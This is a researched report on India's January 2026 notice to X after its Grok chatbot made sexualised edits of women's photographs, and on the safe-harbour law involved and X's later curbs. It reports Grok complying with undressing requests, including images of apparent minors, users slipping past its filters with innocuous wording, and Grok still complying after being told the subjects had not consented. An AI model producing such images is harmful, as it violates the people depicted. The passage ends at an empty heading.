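# India's January 2026 notice to X over obscene images made with Grok

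## The images on X and the complaints that reached the Indian government

On 2 January 2026 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) ordered the social network X to take down obscene and sexualised images of women that users had made with Grok, an AI chatbot available on the site. The ministry also told X to review how Grok works and to report within 72 hours on what it had done. It warned that the company could lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts. For about a week before the notice, people on X had been replying to photographs of women, often strangers, and having Grok post versions with the clothing changed or removed.

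Indian law treats X as an intermediary, a service that receives, stores or transmits content on behalf of others. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) gives intermediaries a safe harbour, which protects them from liability for other people's content if they meet certain conditions. The complaints about Grok concerned non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or intimate pictures of a real person, including AI-generated ones, made or shared without that person's consent.

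### Grok and its editing feature

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok in November 2023. Press accounts of how xAI stood to X in January 2026 contradict one another. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, wrote that xAI owns X. The ministry described Grok as a service that X had developed, according to The Hitavada's *Govt directs X to remove vulgar, unlawful content*, while *IT Ministry orders X to ‘audit’ and cease morphed pictures of women* (2026) has Grok as a separate firm under X's holding company. The best evidence is a regulator's finding from June 2026, for which both companies made written submissions: the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). X Corp., which runs the network, and xAI had been sister companies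 under one parent, X.AI Holdings Corp., since 28 March 2025. (SpaceX became the direct owner of that parent on 2 February 2026, a month after the notice.) The ministry therefore wrote to the sister of the firm that had built Grok.

People could reach Grok through a chat function inside X, through a separate website and app, or through @Grok, an account on X that xAI operated. Pictures made in the chat function or on the website stayed private unless the user shared a link to them, but the @Grok account posted its pictures publicly. A user who replied to somebody's photograph, tagged @Grok and typed an instruction got the altered picture back in the same thread, visible to anyone reading it. Users could do this without the consent or knowledge of the person in the photograph. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, learned from her notifications that it was happening to her after she posted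 a New Year's Eve picture, as she recounted in Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). When she protested on X, other users asked Grok for more explicit versions.

Most mentions of @Grok were replies to other people's posts. Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts mentioning the account from the last week of December for *Grok Unleashed*, a paper for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies online platforms. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. In at least a quarter of all the mentions, the user asked for an image.

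Grok could edit pictures on X about eight months before an editing button appeared in late December 2025, though several reports, including The Wire's, trace the trouble to that button. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, xAI began letting users create images by describing them to @Grok in March 2025, and let them edit existing pictures the same way about a month later. In May 2025 an investigative report showed the account answering requests to remove women's clothes and posting the results publicly, after which similar requests began to receive a stock refusal, according to Digital Camera World. In July xAI introduced a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping the original person's face recognisable.

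The "Edit Image" button followed on 23 and 24 December. It appeared on images across X, including other people's, and clicking it took the user to Grok's own website. The edited image stayed there unless the user downloaded it or posted it back to X. The button therefore cannot by itself explain the pictures that appeared under strangers' posts, which came mainly through @Grok. The Commissioner nonetheless held that the button had raised the risk, perhaps because many people learned from it that they could alter any photograph on the site.

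The two companies told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" then found innocuous-sounding words that got past Grok's filters, and that the companies began investigating on 28 December. That day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls whose ages it put at between 12 and 16. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. This fourteenfold rise slowed only when X began restricting the feature.

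### How many images

Reuters made the first count to circulate widely. Its reporters read every public request to Grok during ten minutes around midday on the US east coast on 2 January and found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, most of them targeting young women. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly complied in seven more, together a little over a quarter of the attempts. The sample was very small, and Reuters did not try to estimate the total. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so a later count would have missed them.

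Bouchaud studied a far larger set, 20,000 images that @Grok posted for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, collected without filtering for content. He had a Google AI model label each image and checked 100 by hand. Of the images, 53% showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people presented as women. About 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This widely quoted figure covers every picture of a young-looking person, clothed or not, and includes some 18-year-olds, who are adults. Bouchaud went through this group by hand and found 30 images, or 0.15% of the total, of young, sometimes very young, women and girls in minimal attire. Some of the children in his material looked younger than five. He did not claim the collection was exhaustive, and it ends two days into the surge that began with Musk's posts on 31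 December, so it shows the mix of images better than their number.

There are three estimates of the number of images. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, analysed everything @Grok posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and estimated that it was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Bloomberg published her figure in *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). It covers a single day near the height of the trend, so multiplying it out over weeks would be a mistake.

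Conger and colleagues, writing in the New York Times, took their total of 4.4 million posts from an analytics company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to identify pictures of women and one to identify sexual pictures, and reviewed a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

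The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January as sexualised. The group believed Grok had made 4.6 million images, which would mean about three million were sexualised, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* (2026). Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on only 101 such images in the sample, so sampling chance alone makes it uncertain by roughly a fifth in either direction.

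Converted to hourly rates, the three estimates are about 6,700, 8,300 and 11,400 images. They are closer than these figures suggest, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children and counted ordinary swimwear as revealing clothing, whereas the New York Times counted only women and gave its figure as a minimum. Comparisons with older deepfake sites are rough at best, since a bikini picture is different from the explicit videos on those sites. Still, one of the largest deepfake forums held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, and @Grok was posting several times that many sexualised images in a day.

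None of these studies measured consent. The classifiers labeled what a picture showed, and nobody could ask the people in it whether they had agreed. The closest evidence is Bouchaud's finding that the person calling on Grok was almost always someone other than the original poster, but that finding covers all mentions of Grok, not just requests for images.

None of these counts isolates India either. Bouchaud broke down his 50,000 mentions by language, with English far ahead of Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese, but many Indians post in English and the breakdown does not list countries. He also identified more than 350 public figures in the images, including the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, which shows that some of the subjects were Indian but not how many. The ministry had none of these numbers when it issued the notice. Even Reuters' ten-minute count, taken at midday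 on the American east coast, came at half past ten at night in Delhi, after the notice had gone out. The government had instead received individual cases and complaints.

### The week before the notice

On 29 December the ministry had already sent all intermediaries an advisory, a letter that reminds companies of their duties but may not be legally binding, a point that is disputed. In passages quoted in PTI's *Act on obscene, unlawful content or face consequences* (2025), the ministry reminded them that safe harbour depends on "due diligence", the duties that the IT Rules of 2021 place on them, and said they needed to be more consistent and rigorous in finding and removing obscene material. It asked them to review their moderation and compliance systems at once and threatened prosecution if they fell short. It also reminded them that they must remove sexual images of a person, including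 impersonations, within 24 hours of a complaint from that person or someone acting for them. According to SCC Online's *MeitY Advisory to Social Media Platforms on Unlawful Online Content*, larger social networks also had to use automated tools to stop such material from spreading.

The advisory did not single out Grok. The ministry cited remarks by judges, discussions in Parliament and concerns from law enforcement. It is doubtful that Grok prompted the advisory, since the case that drew the Indian press came a day later. On 30 December a film journalism outlet posted a photograph of two Bollywood actors, and users replied by asking Grok to undress and sexualise them. Grok often did so, according to The Hindu's *X's Grok used to undress Bollywood actors, female social media users*, and did the same to women with no public profile who had posted a picture of themselves. X's help pages forbade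 sharing intimate images produced without the subject's consent. By 2 January Deccan Herald was reporting that the practice had gone on for several days and that its targets included well-known actresses.

*‘Hey Grok, undress her’* (Puzhakkal, 2026), written for the fact-checking site NewsMeter, reports that the trend in India began as a joke, with supporters of political parties and fan clubs using Grok to add public figures to photographs or remove them, and turned into abuse within days. Puzhakkal found accounts that impersonated women, posted stolen photographs and asked Grok to undress "me", after which men asked for more in the replies. Such accounts also make the statistics less reliable, because an impostor altering a stolen picture looks in the data like a woman editing her own. Some of the requests were communal, with Islamophobic groups asking Grok to put women in burqas. Other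 users scolded the women for immodesty and wanted them in saris. Not all of the users were anonymous. One man who repeatedly asked Grok to strip a woman had a verified account with about 40,000 followers, which disappeared after other users criticised him.

Officials first raised Grok with X on 31 December, when the ministry called in two senior X executives. It feared that people would use the editing feature to shame and harass others online, including politicians, a separate concern from obscene images. Storyboard18's *India issues formal notice to X over alleged misuse of Grok* (2026) reports that the executives demonstrated how the prompts worked. In one example reported from the discussion, a user who asked Grok to remove "the most racist person" from a photograph of Musk with other technology executives might find that it removed Musk. The officials were not reassured and told X to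 comply with Indian law. X's Indian staff passed the matter to the company's global compliance team. They had few senior colleagues in India to turn to, because X had been without a designated head for the country since its policy chief left in September 2023.

Nearly everything public about this meeting comes from one newspaper report, Mint's *Inside the 48-hour Grok crisis that put X in MeitY’s crosshairs* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources and which Storyboard18 summarised. Neither X nor the ministry answered Mint's questions. According to Storyboard18's summary, X's broader defence was that most of the objectionable content resulted from users' prompts, not from the AI acting on its own.

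On 1 January 2026, Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, wrote to Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, about sexual images made with Grok. Some newspapers, including The Hitavada, date her letter to 2 January, but India Today NE's *MP Priyanka Chaturvedi flags misuse of AI tool ‘Grok’* (2026) reports that it is dated 1 January, and The Tribune also reports that she wrote it that Thursday. She wrote that men were using fake accounts to post photographs of women and have Grok reduce the women's clothing, and that women who posted their own pictures were also targets. She called this a breach of privacy and "also criminal". She also faulted Grok for carrying out the requests, and asked Vaishnaw to press X for safeguards inside its AI applications. She warned that similar abuse was going largely unchecked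 on other large platforms.

Chaturvedi sat on the parliamentary committee that oversees information technology, and Vaishnaw cited that committee's work when he spoke on 2 January. He said it had recommended tough measures to make social media answerable for what they publish, and Storyboard18 quoted him as saying that "intervention is required". In the notice, which it sent at about seven that evening, the ministry cited representations from "various parliamentary stakeholders" and, like Chaturvedi, emphasised fake accounts. Someone with direct knowledge of events told Mint that the notice surprised X, which had left the meeting two days earlier believing that the two sides were still talking.

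## The notice of 2 January and its basis in Indian law

Ajit Kumar, the ministry's joint secretary for cyber laws, signed the notice, which was addressed to X's Chief Compliance Officer for India. Copies went to the home ministry and to the national commissions for women and for child rights, according to LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026). The ministry concluded that the abuse of Grok reflected a "serious failure of platform-level safeguards and enforcement mechanisms" and that X was not adequately following the IT Act or the IT Rules. The notice gave no figures and listed no individual posts.

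### What X had to do

X had to begin an immediate review of how Grok processed prompts, produced answers and handled images, and of its safety guardrails. The ministry wanted Grok not to generate, promote or facilitate nudity, sexualisation or other unlawful content in any form. Read literally, this would rule out a nude drawing of an imaginary person, which was not what people had complained about. X also had to enforce its terms of service and AI policies against offenders, if necessary by suspending or closing their accounts, and to remove unlawful material without destroying evidence. Its compliance had to be continuous and open to audit.

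The Action Taken Report, X's written account of its measures, was due within 72 hours, by the evening of Monday 5 January. According to The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*, it had to cover the technical and organisational steps X had taken or proposed for Grok, the Chief Compliance Officer's part in overseeing them, and X's action against offending content, users and accounts. X also had to explain how it would report crimes to the authorities, which section 33 of India's code of criminal procedure requires for certain offences. The ministry pointed out that these include organised crime, and that organised crime includes cybercrime. This reasoning seems weak for most of the Grok requests, because the Indian offence of organised crime concerns criminal syndicates, and most of the requests seem to have come from individuals.

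The ministry threatened to act without further notice against X, its "responsible officers" and any users who had broken the law if X failed to comply. The officers could be liable mainly under section 85 of the IT Act, which holds the people running a company responsible for its offences unless they can show that they did not know of them or took due care to prevent them. Rule 4(1)(a) of the IT Rules also requires a large social network to appoint a Chief Compliance Officer, who is personally liable for certain failures. The person who received the notice therefore had reason to take it seriously, even if the company doubted its legal force.

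### How a platform loses safe harbour

Safe harbour under section 79(1) of the IT Act covers only "third party information". To qualify, a platform must not initiate a transmission, choose its recipient, or select or modify its contents. It must also observe due diligence and any guidelines the government prescribes. Under section 79(3), it loses the protection if it helped to commit the unlawful act, or if it fails to remove unlawful material promptly after learning of it or after the government notifies it.

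In January 2026, the due diligence duties in rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules required platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep out several kinds of material, including anything obscene, pornographic, paedophilic or invasive of a person's bodily privacy. Rule 3(1)(d) gave platforms 36 hours to remove unlawful material after a court or government order. Rule 3(2)(b) gave them 24 hours to act on a complaint about any image, including an artificially morphed one, that showed the complainant's private parts, full or partial nudity or a sexual act, as S.S. Rana & Co.'s *Concerns Mount Around AI Guardrails As Grok Goes On An Undressing Spree* (2026) explains. Rule 4 adds duties for networks with at least five million registered users in India, including X.

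A platform that breaks these rules can lose safe harbour, which removes a defence but is not itself a penalty. Someone must still sue or prosecute X, and a prosecutor must prove every element of an ordinary offence, including any required knowledge or intent. The ministry cannot end the protection by letter, since the question arises only when X relies on section 79 in court. The ministry's wording was conditional, though S.S. Rana & Co. read the notice as a statement that X had no safe harbour in this case. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images*, X still had its immunity even after the ministry had found its first reply inadequate.

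The ministry also overstated one of X's duties. According to the full text in *'Grave violation of dignity'*, it described rule 4(4) as an obligation to use automated tools to prevent the spread of "obscene, vulgar and indecent content". The rule calls on platforms to identify depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and exact copies of material they have already removed. Until February 2026, platforms had only to "endeavour" to deploy automated tools for this purpose. An amendment then removed that word, according to Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*. The ministry would have had a stronger case under rule 3(1)(b), which requires reasonable efforts, since a site as large as X can hardly make such efforts without automated tools.

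The ministry's paraphrase of rule 3(2)(b) mentioned sexual acts and impersonation but left out nudity and morphed images, the parts of the rule that best fit what Grok was producing.

### A photograph altered to show a bikini

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photograph, a stranger asks Grok to put her in a bikini, and the result appears under her post. Rule 3(2)(b) fits this case best, because a bikini arguably amounts to partial nudity and the picture is an artificially morphed image. If she or someone acting for her complains, X has 24 hours to remove it. Rule 3(1)(b) probably applies too, because the picture invades her bodily privacy, but it requires only reasonable efforts from X. Rule 4(4) does not apply, since the picture shows neither rape nor a child.

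It is much less clear that anyone has committed one of the crimes the ministry listed:

- Section 67 of the IT Act covers obscene material, meaning material that is lascivious, appeals to prurient interest or tends to deprave and corrupt. Ordinary swimwear pictures appear in newspapers every day, so a prosecutor would have to rely heavily on the context, such as the request and the replies.
- Section 67A covers sexually explicit acts, and wearing a bikini is not one. The maximum sentence under these two sections is seven years in prison and a fine of one million rupees.
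- Section 66E does turn on consent. It punishes anyone who captures, publishes or transmits an image of a person's private area without consent, in circumstances that violate their privacy, and it counts private parts covered by underwear. But Grok invents the body it shows. A court would have to accept that a fabricated body is an image of hers, and that a bikini counts as underwear.
- The Indecent Representation of Women (Prohibition) Act, 1986 covers depictions of a woman's body that are indecent or that denigrate women. It may be the closest match, and the ministry echoed it by writing that users were trying to "indecently denigrate" women. Parliament passed it with print and advertising in mind, though, so its application to a chatbot's output is open to argument.

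The ministry also cited "relevant provisions" of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's 2023 criminal code, but did not specify which offences it meant to apply to the images themselves.

The law is stricter if the person in the photograph is under 18. Section 67B covers both creating and publishing such material, and it applies to indecent as well as explicit depictions of children. The ministry also cited the Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act, 2012 and an older law on publications harmful to young people.

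The woman in this example can therefore get the picture removed, but she may not be able to have anyone convicted for it. The same uncertainty weakens the ministry's main threat, the loss of safe harbour. Without that protection X would face the offences just described, which are hardest to prove for the bikini pictures that made up so much of the trend. The threat is stronger for explicit images and images of children. X's own rules might not prohibit the bikini pictures either, because the acceptable use policy that S.S. Rana & Co. quote forbids "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", and a bikini picture is not obviously pornographic.

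### Whether a ministry letter can bind X

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, argues that neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules give the ministry power to issue general compliance directions or advisories, Supreme Court Observer reports. The notice's wording partly supports this objection, because the ministry invoked the government's powers under the Act and the Rules in general, without naming a provision that lets it order a company to review an AI system.

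In the ministry's defence, the notice went to one company rather than being a general direction, and it largely restated duties that X already had. Rule 4(9) lets the ministry call for additional information from large networks, which seems to cover the Action Taken Report, and X must remove certain unlawful material whether or not the ministry writes to it. The review of Grok, the most ambitious part of the notice, is harder to justify. X could arguably have refused it without breaking a specific rule, but might then have had to persuade a court that it had made reasonable efforts without such a review.

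Section 69A of the IT Act gives the government a formal power to block content, but this would not have helped much. Its grounds include national security and public order but not obscenity, and it does not let officials demand changes to a product. Officials must also give written reasons, a committee must review their orders, and an affected user whom they can identify must have a chance to respond. Human Rights Watch (2026) traces these safeguards to the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*.

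Officials have increasingly relied on section 79(3)(b) instead, which removes a platform's safe harbour if it ignores a government notification about unlawful material. They send many of these notifications through Sahyog, an online portal. X challenged the practice in the Karnataka High Court in March 2025. It argued that section 79 only creates an exemption from liability, and that the government can order blocking only under section 69A, which has safeguards. Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025. According to The Quint's *Karnataka High Court declines to issue notice on DIGIPUB plea*, he upheld section 79(3)(b) as a standalone power to issue blocking orders. He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens. JURIST's *India dispatch* criticises the judgment for failing to engage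 properly with X's arguments.

The ruling was in force when the ministry sent the notice, but X had appealed it on 14 November 2025 (Plumber, *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal*, 2025). X told the appeal judges that it had complied with 26,641 of the government's 29,118 removal requests in the first half of 2025, or about 91% (South First, *Karnataka HC seeks Union government's response on X Corp's petition*, 2026). On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed the appeal and three related cases while it considered the government's request to hear them itself (Bar & Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). The Bombay High Court was still applying the stay on 11 September (Free Press Journal, *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*).

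Even if the government wins, the case will settle only part of the dispute over the notice. The Karnataka ruling supports orders to take down unlawful content, but not obviously an order to examine how a chatbot handles prompts. Because the ministry listed no posts, X could also argue that the notice did not identify which images to remove.

On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed a rule that would strengthen such letters. Draft rule 3(4) would require platforms to obey any written clarification, advisory, direction or code of practice from the ministry, and doing so would be part of the due diligence on which safe harbour depends. Each direction would have to state its legal basis and be consistent with the Act and the Rules. Until then, no rule had expressly tied safe harbour to obeying the ministry's directions, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). The ministry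 called the change "clarificatory" but also said it wanted to make its directions easier to enforce, which suggests that it saw a weakness in the existing rules.

SFLC.in, a digital rights organisation, objects in its *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* that the proposal would bypass Parliament. The government must lay new rules before Parliament, but under the proposal it could issue binding advisories without doing so. The ministry took comments until 29 April. In August an official said that it might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the package, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that it had. The ministry was still issuing advisories, and Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that one asked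 platforms to tell users about government takedown notices.

### Whether safe harbour covers pictures made by the platform's own AI

It is debatable whether a picture made by Grok counts as third-party information. A user supplies the instruction, but the software produces the picture and xAI's account posts it. X has blamed users' prompts. Supreme Court Observer counters that the model's configuration, training data and filters also shape the result, and that the platform controls all of these.

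In *MySpace Inc. v. Super Cassettes Industries* (2016), a music company sued over songs that users had uploaded. The Delhi High Court let MySpace keep its safe harbour even though its software automatically changed the files' format and added advertisements. In *Christian Louboutin SAS v. Nakul Bajaj* (2018), a shoe designer sued a website that sold luxury goods, and the same court reasoned that a business taking an active part in sales could forfeit safe harbour. Grok looks more like the active seller, because it changes what a photograph shows, while MySpace's software left the songs themselves unchanged. Section 79 requires that a platform not modify the information it transmits.

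The distinction between active and passive platforms is not settled law. In 2020 a larger bench of the same court, hearing a dispute between Amazon and the direct-selling company Amway, found no basis for it in section 79. That ruling is of limited help to X, because the statute's ban on modifying information does not depend on the distinction.

X might do better to argue that xAI, its sister company, was a third party and that the @Grok account was, legally, another user of its site. The ministry contradicted this when it described Grok as "developed by you". A court might also be reluctant to treat X as a neutral host for a service that it had built into its own product. But if the argument succeeded, X would keep its safe harbour and the claim would instead be against xAI, to which the ministry had not addressed the notice.

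The ministry treated X as an intermediary that risked losing safe harbour through poor due diligence. But if Grok's pictures are not third-party information, X never had safe harbour for them, and no review or report could preserve it. Deshpande and Anam (2026), in *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India's Response to the Grok Debacle*, point out that Indian law reached Grok only through X's duties as a social network, so the same images from a standalone chatbot might fall outside the rules.

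The government has not settled the matter since. In July 2026 Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and information technology, told Parliament that whether an AI service counts as an intermediary depends on the service's nature and functions, as *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports. In November officials were considering withdrawing safe harbour from platforms that use algorithms to rank, recommend or suppress content. The proposal was at an early stage and would need Parliament's approval, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*.

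### Obscenity or consent

In the notice, the ministry wrote of obscene, vulgar and indecent content and of women's dignity and privacy, but did not use the word "consent". Deshpande and Anam, lawyers at the Internet Freedom Foundation, argue that this misses the central harm. They say that making a sexual image of a person without her agreement violates her, whether or not a court would find the image obscene. They also argue that an obscenity test brings in moral and cultural standards that have little to do with the victim.

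The bikini example supports them, because the picture may be lawful under the obscenity provisions even though the woman in it has good reason to object. The test can also wrongly cover explicit pictures that an adult has willingly made of herself. It does not protect the women whom users asked Grok to put in burqas, since those pictures contain no nudity.

But Indian law also protects people in ways that do not depend on obscenity. Under Rule 3(2)(b), the person in the image, or someone acting for her, can complain without having to show that the image is obscene. The rule's wording on morphed images might even cover the burqa pictures, though this seems untested. In October 2025 the ministry had also issued a procedure for removing non-consensual intimate imagery. It sets out steps for victims and platforms and covers morphed pictures, according to Khaitan & Co's *MEITY issues advisory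 on hosting of mature content in India by intermediaries* (2026). The ministry could have based the notice on these instruments and would then have had less need for the language of vulgarity.

They would not have answered the whole criticism. A woman can complain only once she knows that a picture exists, and by then strangers may have seen and copied it. Deshpande and Anam want developers to test their systems for such abuse and build in safeguards before release. The ministry came close to this when it ordered X to review Grok's guardrails, but it defined the goal as preventing nudity and sexualisation. A filter built for that goal would measure how much skin a picture shows, without needing to check whether the person in the photograph had agreed to the change.

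## X's response and what followed in India

On Saturday 3 January, Musk wrote in reply to a post about "inappropriate images" that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to The Hindu's *Grok user making illegal content will suffer same consequence* (2026). X's safety account repeated the warning the next day and added that X removes illegal content, including child sexual abuse material, permanently suspends accounts and works with governments and police. IANS's *X says it acts against illegal content* (2026) treated this statement as the company's response to the notice.

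Both statements held the person typing the prompt responsible. This suited X legally because safe harbour covers only other people's content, and The Hindu's *X tells IT Ministry it is ‘in compliance’ with Indian law* (2026) interpreted Musk's post as an appeal to that protection. Both statements also covered only illegal content. A bikini picture of an adult may not be illegal in India, so X could have kept its word without acting against much of the trend.

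### The reply of 7 January and the second notice

The Action Taken Report was due on Monday 5 January. Sinha (2026) reports in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy* that X asked for two more days, and the ministry moved the deadline to 5 p.m. on Wednesday 7 January. X replied that day. Neither side appears to have published the reply, and press accounts of it rely on anonymous officials.

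According to PTI's *Reply not adequate* (2026), X wrote that it respected Indian law and that India was a big market for it, and described its policies on removing misleading posts and non-consensual sexual images. A senior official told The Hindu that X had insisted it was "in compliance" and had cited its ban on non-consensual intimate imagery. That ban was in place throughout the surge, so citing it did little to explain why the pictures had spread.

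Officials told PTI that X's reply was inadequate, though neither "an eyewash nor defiant". It lacked details of what X had taken down, what it had done about the Grok images and how it would prevent a repeat. The official who spoke to The Hindu did not mention any commitment from X to add safeguards to Grok.

The ministry asked for the missing information at once and followed up with a second notice. Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* reports that by then X had also told the government it had blocked the content officials had flagged and would act against accounts that prompted Grok for non-consensual obscene material. The notice of 2 January had listed no posts, so officials presumably flagged this content separately. The officials objected that X was offering to punish users without explaining what would stop Grok from making the pictures, and they wanted a step-by-step account.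 Supreme Court Observer reports that the ministry's questions extended to Grok's architecture, data inputs and filters. The ministry was pressing hardest for the technical review, the demand with the weakest legal basis.

### 3,500 items and 600 accounts

On Sunday 11 January, government sources said that X had "accepted its mistake", would comply with Indian law and would not allow obscene imagery in future. According to PTI's *Grok AI obscene content* (2026), they also said that about 3,500 pieces of content had been blocked and more than 600 accounts deleted. The admission and both figures come from unnamed officials, through news agencies, and X does not appear to have confirmed any of them publicly. The figures may well have come from X, since the ministry had been demanding that sort of detail. The admission is harder to assess because the sources did not specify the mistake. X could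 have been apologising for slow moderation without accepting that it should have built Grok differently.

It is also unclear whether "blocked" means that X deleted the posts everywhere or only hid them from users in India. Either way, 3,500 is a small number, about 0.2% of the at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women that The New York Times had estimated in nine days. The comparison is somewhat unfair to X, because the newspaper counted images worldwide, while the officials may have counted only material connected with India. The 600 accounts also look few beside the roughly 8,500 users in Bouchaud's one-week sample, though many of those users had asked for nothing sexual.

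### What X changed in Grok

There is poor evidence for the earliest reported change, that xAI had "hidden the media feature". Storyboard18's *X responds to MeitY notice on Grok misuse* quoted this from an automated reply that Grok produced when the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 asked it for comment. A chatbot's output is not a reliable account of its maker's decisions. Hiding a gallery of past pictures would also not prevent users from making new ones.

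On Friday 9 January the @Grok account announced that only paying subscribers could now generate and edit images. This was meant to make it easier to identify anyone who misused the tool, because X would hold their card details. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that this was unconvincing, because people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. The limit stopped free users from getting pictures through @Grok's public replies. However, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported the Associated Press's finding on 15 January that free users could still edit photographs with the "Edit image" button on X and on Grok's own website and app.

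X went further on 14 January. It said it had taken technical measures to stop all users, including subscribers, from using the @Grok account to edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis and underwear. Targeting clothing made sense because a filter against nudity would have changed little. Even during the surge, Grok typically refused to make nude images but agreed to put people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

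In the same announcement, X said it would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as DW quoted it. Some reports merged this limit with the separate editing ban and described the ban as applying only where such pictures were illegal.

No one outside X could tell from its wording whether the block covered India, because Indian law on bikini pictures is unsettled. The block also applied only to the @Grok account and to Grok inside X, not to Grok's separate website and app.

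### What Grok could still produce

The Associated Press also generated pictures of people in bikinis from a free account in California. This did not show that X had broken its promise, because the editing ban covered the @Grok account and the block on image generation applied only where such images were illegal. But people could still make the pictures elsewhere in Grok and post them to X themselves.

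*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a think tank's analysis from mid-January found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority of the user-made Grok content it examined. This finding does not establish how much of the content depicted real people or whether they had consented.

After X announced its new curbs, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok prompts written to resemble real abuse. *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported on 3 February that the chatbot still made sexualised images after users warned that the subjects did not consent. In the first round Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts, and in 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had said that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated. In a second round it complied with 29 of 43, according to the security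 company Malwarebytes. The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the difference could be due to chance. Competing systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts, which suggests that xAI could have prevented much of this with methods already used elsewhere.

The same investigation found one improvement, which the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* also reported. Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the flood of sexualised images seen in early January. This mattered to women whose pictures had appeared under their own posts, because the public replies had exposed them to everyone in the thread. The remaining abuse was less visible, so it was harder for its targets to discover and complain about.

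Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the safeguards stopped the more obvious requests but that users could also get around them with creative prompting. By 19 March xAI had restricted its image tool on the website and app to paying subscribers as well. In June, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

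The companies continued to pursue users. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. In November, facing new lawsuits in the United States, X published a long statement on protecting children. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, found its tone much more serious than that of Musk's first reactions, which had included laughing at the images.

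The ministry had asked X to remove images, punish users and fix Grok. If the unnamed officials are right, X removed some images and deleted some accounts within nine days. X also limited who could use Grok's image tools and what they could ask for. But it announced these limits for users in general while several other governments were also pressing it, and no public evidence shows that the Indian notices caused them. It is not publicly known whether xAI also retrained the underlying model. There is also no sign that X gave the ministry the technical review the ministry had ordered.

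### Safe harbour after the notice

X does not appear to have been prosecuted in India over the images, and no court is known to have denied it safe harbour for them. Officials had already played down the threat to X's safe harbour on 7 January. When PTI asked whether X still had this protection, government sources discussed its loss only in the context of a case filed in court. They added that the protection was for intermediaries like X, not for Grok itself. This does not fit easily with the notice, in which the ministry had warned X about its safe harbour because of images Grok made.

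Sinha attributes the ministry's restraint partly to politics. The ministry had been more aggressive in earlier disputes, once sending law enforcement officers to deliver notices. In January 2026, X's owner was a politically connected American, and the Trump administration was pushing for deregulation of content and AI. The extra two days and the mild description of X's reply fit this reading. They also fit the simpler explanation that the ministry had little to gain from a court case in which X could have challenged the ministry's power to order the review and its use of obscenity law against bikini pictures.

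On 5 August L. Murugan, the junior minister for information and broadcasting, repeated the threat in a written reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, according to IANS's *Govt to ensure internet remains free from obscene content, deepfakes* (2026). He was referring to social media platforms in general.

### The February 2026 amendment

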